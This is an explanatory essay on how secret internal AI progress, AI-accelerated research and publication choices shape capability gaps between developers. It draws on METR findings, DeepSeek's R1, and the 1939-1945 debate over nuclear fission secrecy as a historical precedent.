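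In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user estimates the gap between unreleased and public models from METR's chart. Two unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates. The index was rising by 29 points a year, so the gap is about three weeks of progress. With a three-week gap, the internal horizon in the METR example would be 31 hours instead of 86. However, this is one reader's estimate for two models, and the gap may have been larger at other times.

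Companies can also disclose a result in a way that makes it sound less important. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

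### AI that speeds up AI research

A delay of a few weeks hides little progress when research is slow and much more when AI is accelerating it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI to make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, four times as fast by March 2027, and fifty times as fast by that September. It keeps its strongest systems for its own research and sells a smaller one. The public learns about the most dangerous system in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to a newspaper.

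If OpenBrain's public models always lag its internal ones by six months, the delay hides more progress as research speeds up. At 1.5 times the old speed, six months contain nine months' worth of progress at the old pace. At four times the speed they contain two years' worth, and at fifty times, 25 years' worth. At fifty times the speed, even a one-month delay would hide more than four years' worth.

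In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for fully automated coding about three years later, mostly because it now expected less help from AI before that point. It has since moved its forecasts partly back toward the earlier dates because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the doubling in speed is several months ahead of the original scenario.

A company that keeps a new model to itself can also use it to build the next one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment on how much this might help. METR randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its Claude Fable 5, released about four months later, and eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

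This was a pilot, and a task with a single number to improve suits today's models well. Research as a whole probably speeds up much less, because people also have to choose what to study and wait for experiments. If four months of exclusive access made all of a company's research 1.8 times as fast, the company would gain 3.2 months of progress, compared with less than two weeks if research were only 10% faster.

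*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI does more research labour, the extra labour adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces better AI. Davidson was surprised by how strong the first step already is. The second is less certain, since researchers also need chips for experiments. Anthropic's speed seems to have doubled without being limited by chips, which is evidence against the view of some economists that extra labour would achieve very little. But a shortage of chips could still slow progress later, and some algorithms may show their value only in larger training runs. In that case, a company with a secret research model would pull ahead for a while and then, like its competitors, have to build data centres.

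### When publication causes the jump

Publishing a method can also produce a jump, because many developers can use it at the same time. In the opening example, a company that published all five improvements on the same day would give its rivals the full 150% at once.

The closest real case is R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. OpenAI had shown with o1 that reinforcement learning could produce such a model, but had not published its method. DeepSeek's paper explained much of how to do it. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, and had it attempt many problems several times each. Most of the problems were in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, then made attempts that scored above the average for the same problem more likely and the rest less likely. This meant DeepSeek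 did not have to train a second model to judge how promising each attempt was.

During this training, the model's single-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, the researchers therefore began with a few thousand readable examples, followed by reinforcement learning, further training on about 800,000 selected answers, and another round of reinforcement learning. The paper also described two approaches that failed, which spared other teams some unsuccessful experiments.

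DeepSeek released the weights but not the training data or the code. Within a week, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that a small model had learned to check its own work on a number puzzle, for about $30. Replacing the details that DeepSeek left out took about two months. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published algorithm to a model with 32 billion parameters, which scored only 30% on AIME, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for a model of that size. The team found several changes that raised the score to 50%, and published them in March.

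The move to reasoning models began before DeepSeek released R1. Google had released an experimental one in December 2024, and Moonshot published its own on the same day as DeepSeek. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress on several measures accelerated around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, before DeepSeek's paper. So the jump began with a method that OpenAI had kept secret for ten months, and publication then helped smaller developers build reasoning models too.

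The R1 paper did not leave all developers permanently level. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models came closest to the best closed ones around the time of R1's release in January 2025. By the time of the analysis, they were eight to ten months behind on benchmarks with private questions and four to six months behind on public ones. But R1 is itself an open model, so the narrow gap in January 2025 mostly reflects how good R1 was and is weak evidence of how much other developers gained from the paper.

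Openness didn't prevent surprise either. DeepSeek published a detailed report on V3 in December 2024 and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. Nvidia's shares didn't fall until a month later, after R1 drew investors' attention. People outside the field seldom read training papers, and those who do may not know how good the finished model will be.

Publication makes jumps in progress smaller if developers publish each method soon after they find it. Rivals then advance in many small steps, and everyone can see why. For reasoning models, OpenAI would have had to publish what it knew in late 2023, when the knowledge was most useful to its competitors.

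### What outsiders can work out

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a developer has more easily than they can find out about its new training ideas. A large data centre appears in satellite images, planning documents and company accounts. Outsiders can learn more about progress from these sources when more of it comes from scale rather than new ideas.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. They thought growth in computing power had contributed even more to progress. At the eight-month rate, six months of unpublished algorithmic improvements would be equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much computing power. An outsider who counted only a developer's chips would miss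 that gain but would see the larger part of the developer's progress.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of the algorithmic gains. The earlier estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over eleven years, but they could attribute less than a hundredfold to a long list of separate improvements. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage grows with computing power. This makes the number of chips a better guide to ordinary progress. But a rare secret idea of the same kind would most help the companies with the most chips, and nobody could detect it by counting chips.

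Anthropic's recent acceleration shows the limits of tracking hardware. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute. This is compatible with the earlier finding that computing power explains most of the difference between frontier models, because that study compared developers with one another, while METR compared one developer with its own past. A government that tracked chip purchases could have ranked the companies fairly well and still missed that one of them had doubled its rate of progress.

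Hiring offers weaker clues, because job advertisements and the movement of well-known researchers can reveal what a company is working on but not whether it has succeeded. These clues will become less informative as AI does more of the research, because a company could then expand its efforts without advertising any jobs.

Rivals can learn more from products by testing a new model's abilities, timing its answers, or even distilling it, but only if they can access the model. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. This figure compares known models. If American companies had internal models three months ahead of their public ones and Chinese companies had internal models one month ahead of theirs, the real gap would be nine months.

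Even specialists with good public data get the pace wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low. The new measurement was extremely uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November METR's figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though it was measured on different and harder tasks. Some apparent jumps may come from the difficulty of measuring AI, and more openness about training would not remove those.

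### Reporting capabilities without the methods

To avoid being surprised, rivals and officials need to know what a company's best internal model can do, but not how to build it. For example, *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview while withholding the model from general release. Readers learned about the model's dangerous hacking skills before most of them could use it. Publishing the training recipe would have revealed less about those skills and helped competitors more.

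METR's work at Anthropic went further, because outsiders checked the company's account. METR could publish its main conclusions about the pace of research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, those details could help competitors move faster. So a company can warn the public that its research has sped up without explaining how.

Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR. Its staff acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't see it to suggest a better one. The redacted material included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which bears directly on whether a larger jump is coming. Publishing everything would solve this problem but give rivals the methods. Showing the evidence to government specialists and a second evaluator would solve much of it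 with less risk of revealing the methods to rivals.

How quickly findings are published also matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months later. Time horizons currently double in about that time, so the public learned of a possible warning sign about one doubling late.

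A more useful report would come out every month, give the best internal and best public scores on the same tests, and estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An evaluator inside the company could confirm the figures. Competitors would learn how far behind they were, and some might hurry, but they would learn it in small steps and have less reason to panic than after a sudden release. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a month-old report would understate a company's internal horizon by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 3.2 for a gap hidden for six months.

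## The nuclear fission secrecy debate of 1939 to 1945 as a precedent

Like AI companies today, nuclear physicists had to decide how much to publish about a technology that might cause a catastrophe. In 1939 a few of them realised that the discovery of fission might lead to an atomic bomb, and they tried to keep the key measurements from Nazi Germany. Aschenbrenner retells part of the story in *Situational Awareness* as a reason for AI companies to guard their algorithms. But the physicists were also racing a rival whose progress they could not see, so supporters of openness can cite the episode too.

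### The measurement that mattered

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could break uranium into lighter elements, a process called fission. Splitting one nucleus releases very little energy, so a reactor or a bomb needs a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from each fission cause further fissions.

A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough neutrons. If, on average, fewer than one of them split another nucleus, the reaction would die out. If two did, the number of fissions would double at every step, and after about 80 steps the total would roughly equal the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Many neutrons escape or are absorbed without causing fission, so each fission has to release well over one to sustain the reaction.

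Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a reaction that could sustain it. He patented the idea and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Few took him seriously until fission was discovered. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says that people saw Szilard as "kind of a crank", perhaps accurately, because no experiment supported his speculations.

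### Why the first attempt failed

Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), reconstructed Szilard's campaign from letters and interviews. Early in 1939 Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research quiet. Fermi, who thought a chain reaction unlikely, answered "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to say he might later cable a proposal for secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March Joliot-Curie's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

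Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released. The Columbia physicists estimated about two and had already sent papers on their experiments to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to stop publication. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to delay the papers.

At the end of March, Szilard's group cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to hold back its results.

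Joliot-Curie refused to withhold publication. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. If someone else published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany, and a misleading American news release made it seem that the secret was already out. On April 22 *Nature* published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was higher than the true figure of about 2.5.

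Their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Within weeks, scientists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments, which began official research. This response is the episode's best evidence for withholding results. Grace wrote a case study of Szilard for MIRI, an AI safety institute. MIRI's summary of it, *New report* (2015), concludes that the French paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

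Silence might not have delayed other researchers for long. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another after hearing about fission. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) write in *Nuclear Fission* that it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had become more likely, though most physicists thought building one was a task for the next generation. But measuring the neutrons was harder than having the idea. Weart found only two groups doing that kind of experiment, so an agreement between New York and Paris might have gained some months.

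One refusal is enough to break an agreement to withhold research. Ord calls this the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can publish, the group that sees the least danger in publishing decides for everyone. Fermi avoided the problem by accepting a vote, but Joliot-Curie had no part in that vote.

### How American journals began to withhold papers

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its physicists kept publishing. Szilard wanted the government's new uranium committee to organize secrecy, but at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

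Szilard had already held back his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student to delay a thesis. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him an article explaining how a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for bombs, later named plutonium. Turner agreed to postpone publication. In June, scientists as far away as Britain protested when the *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, by two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection.

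Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then begun writing to journal editors. He proposed that they send papers on fission to a committee, which would show the sensitive ones to a few researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates. The editors agreed, though no law required them to, and within a few weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published on fission.

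Physicists accepted a plan much like the one that had failed a year earlier partly because the German army was defeating France that June. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed it six months before. It also helped that nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, and that authors would still get credit. Glenn Seaborg's group sent the *Physical Review* two letters on the discovery of plutonium, which the journal held until after the war, according to a review in Inference of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021). The letters appeared in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

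Breit's system shows that researchers can get recognition without immediately giving their results to rivals. That partly answers Bostrom's point that talented people prefer employers who let them publish. But Wellerstein told Grace that the system grew by stages into military secrecy between 1939 and 1943, and that even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war. Many of the bomb's secrets instead became permanent, which counts against the idea that going from closed to open is easier than the reverse.

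### Whether the graphite secret misled Germany

A reactor that uses natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce.

In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to withhold it. The following January Walther Bothe in Heidelberg concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. German physicists turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Aschenbrenner relies on the same story.

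In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the wartime results with modern data. They express absorption in millibarns, a unit for how readily a nucleus captures a neutron. Pure carbon comes to about 3.2. Bothe put it at 7.5, just under the 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated as the most a working reactor could tolerate. His figure for carbon was wrong, but his graphite was also poor, with an absorption of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the purest graphite in the first American reactor.

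The difference came mainly from boron. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so the seven boron atoms per million in Bothe's graphite more than doubled its absorption. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron in April 1941. In its February 1942 review of the programme, the German army acknowledged the impurity but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon.

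Park and colleagues think that judgement was reasonable. Germany's best graphite had been made from American petroleum coke, but imports stopped in January 1940, and the steel industry was also desperately short of coke. Fermi's tests in the United States in January 1941 were about as discouraging as Bothe's, according to EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program*. The Americans succeeded after finding an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania the following winter, and then heating the graphite to remove other impurities.

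Even Fermi's secret figure was probably right by accident. He reported 3.0 millibarns from commercial graphite that should have absorbed more neutrons, and a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. If he had published, Bothe might have suspected his sample sooner, especially since Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3.0 from theory. Publication would not have given Germany purer graphite, but someone there might have looked harder for it.

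German scientists might also have missed the paper. Ord reports that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the Germans do not seem to have noticed. British physicists had made the same mistake as Bothe until the Americans corrected them, so secrecy also kept useful knowledge from a friendly country. Holding back Turner's article did not gain much against Germany either, because scientists there worked out the plutonium route themselves by July 1940.

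The graphite story therefore supports secrecy much less than it once seemed to. MIRI's summary of Grace's study similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

### What Flerov noticed

In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, was serving in the military. He looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that papers on fission had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume.

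People who favour openness can fairly cite this as a case in which secrecy alerted a rival, but Flerov's letter may have had little effect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. By the time Flerov wrote it, Soviet spies had supplied better evidence. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of Britain's secret report on the bomb. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* credits such intelligence with increasing the Kremlin's interest in its nuclear scientists.

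The spies' later reports show that the withheld methods were valuable. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium was mixed evenly with the moderator, and had calculated in 1940 that these would need enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. In 1943 they learned from espionage that the Americans and British were designing reactors for natural uranium. They reconsidered and almost immediately found that a lattice of separate uranium lumps would work. Secrecy had preserved their mistake for about three years, but a hint was enough to correct it.

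The United States tested a bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviets one to two years, so with perfect secrecy the American lead might have been five or six years instead of four. Spying on this scale weakens the case for relying on secrecy, but the four-year lead that remained was still much longer than any AI company's lead today.

Censoring a detail could show rivals that it mattered. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an account of its atomic bomb project that left out key details. The first version accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The editors removed the sentence from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

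The destruction of Hiroshima may have been the most useful disclosure, because it showed that a bomb could work. Until then, a government that funded a bomb programme risked spending a fortune on something impossible. The Soviet leadership expanded its programme immediately after the bombing.

### Fear of a German bomb

The physicists had good reason to fear a German programme. The German army took over the country's uranium research in September 1939, after several scientists wrote to officials about its military uses, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, explained in a secret memorandum how a small amount of a rare form of uranium could make a bomb. They urged Britain to start work quickly, because the best answer to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a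 similar bomb".

By 1942 Germany had decided against a full-scale effort, but the Allies did not know. Ord finds it puzzling that they did so little spying on the German programme before the invasion of France in 1944. After their own reactor first worked in December 1942, American scientists worried, wrongly, that Germany might have had one for years and stored enough radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 some of them were studying how to make such poisons themselves. They stopped after deciding that a German attack of this kind was unlikely.

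In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German atomic bomb. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing". His regret shows how strongly fear of Germany motivated scientists, but he probably had less influence than it implies, because the letter led only to a small, slow committee. Wellerstein told Grace that the turning point was Britain's 1941 report, which persuaded American science administrators that a bomb was practical. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the three years after September 1942 as in the previous three.

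The British programme had also begun in fear of Germany, so better information might still have slowed the race. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on this episode, advises AI researchers to find out whether they are racing anyone and to be careful when people emphasize secrecy. Ord agrees that some scientists might have stopped if they had learned in 1942 that Germany had given up a serious attempt. But he points out that the Germans would very probably have expanded their programme if they had known how well the American one was going. Before 1942, news of German progress would probably have made the Americans hurry too.

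Each side would therefore have reacted differently to the truth about the other, much as developers do in the race models. The case supports finding out what a rival can do, but it gives little support to publishing methods, since the Allies could have learned that Germany was behind without explaining how to build a reactor. A German announcement would not have reassured them during the war unless inspectors or spies could confirm it.

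### Whether the physicists used their lead for caution

In the summer of 1942, while a group led by Oppenheimer was discussing future bombs, Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could burn the whole planet. The explosion would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth. If these made nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the oceans fuse, the reaction might release enough heat to keep spreading.

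Oppenheimer took this to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The physicists immediately did more calculations and concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. It had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic.

They made this check while fearing that Germany was ahead, so they did not need a lead to be cautious. In the race models' terms, Compton's enmity was below its maximum, because he thought a disaster would be worse than defeat. But the check took only some calculations, so nobody learned whether the project would have accepted a delay of half a year to be more certain.

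Ord criticizes how the group reached its answer, because secrecy prevented outside review and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to work. He thinks the project should have appointed one team to argue against proceeding and another to study the problem independently. In 1954, American scientists preparing the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they had predicted. That error makes it hard to be confident that a few physicists working in secret would have caught a fatal mistake in 1942.

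This supports outside scrutiny of safety claims. It also supports sharing warnings with rivals, since a German test would have been just as dangerous if Teller had been right. German leaders had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Heisenberg could not tell him definitively whether scientists could keep a chain reaction under control.

The American project had a clearer chance to slow down once the German threat had gone. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and Germany surrendered the following May. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944 because his reason for joining no longer applied. Almost all his colleagues stayed, including one who, according to CERN Courier, forgot to think about why he had joined.

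American leaders had new reasons to continue. They hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan without an invasion, and some also wanted to impress the Soviet Union. Szilard reported that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender on known terms, but the petition never reached him.

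The fear that justified seeking a lead can thus pass without those ahead becoming more cautious. This is a reason not to assume that an AI developer will slow down once it is safely ahead. But the precedent is an imperfect test, because the war gave American leaders a strong reason to finish quickly, and a pause would have done little to make the bomb itself safer.

The lead might have been more useful for diplomacy. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Ord writes that Roosevelt was receptive but Churchill rejected the idea. Since Soviet spies were already inside the project, openness would have given away less than Churchill thought. In September 1945 the science administrator Vannevar Bush warned Truman that a secret race "can lead to a very unhappy world". Bush wanted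 to exchange scientific knowledge with the Soviets but not the details of making bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later took a similar approach with other states. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused its terms.

### Differences from AI

Ord warns against assuming that AI will follow the same course as the atomic bomb. The world was at war then, and the main competitors were governments building a weapon. AI has more companies and may also have open academic projects, so more people would have to keep quiet for an agreement like Szilard's to work. The incentives differ too, because Joliot-Curie's group stood to gain money and credit by publishing, whereas an AI company can often earn more by keeping a method secret. Secrecy is therefore easier to start today, but a company's silence is weaker evidence that it is worried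 about safety.

Nuclear programmes also needed rare materials and enormous factories. Britain was ahead in the theory in 1941 but could not afford to build the plants during the war. By 1945 Britain and the United States controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. These physical limits held rivals back even when they knew what to do. Parrack similarly expects America's lead in AI to depend more on chips than on secrets.

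Wartime governments had powers that AI companies lack. They could isolate scientists in the desert, take over a factory's production and prosecute people who revealed secrets. The Soviet Union still obtained perhaps 10,000 pages of documents. Ord expects secrets to be harder to keep in peacetime or a commercial setting. Even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, he thinks key ideas in AI would leak between two months and two years after their discovery. He therefore wants developers to do safety research alongside their other work instead of saving it for the end.
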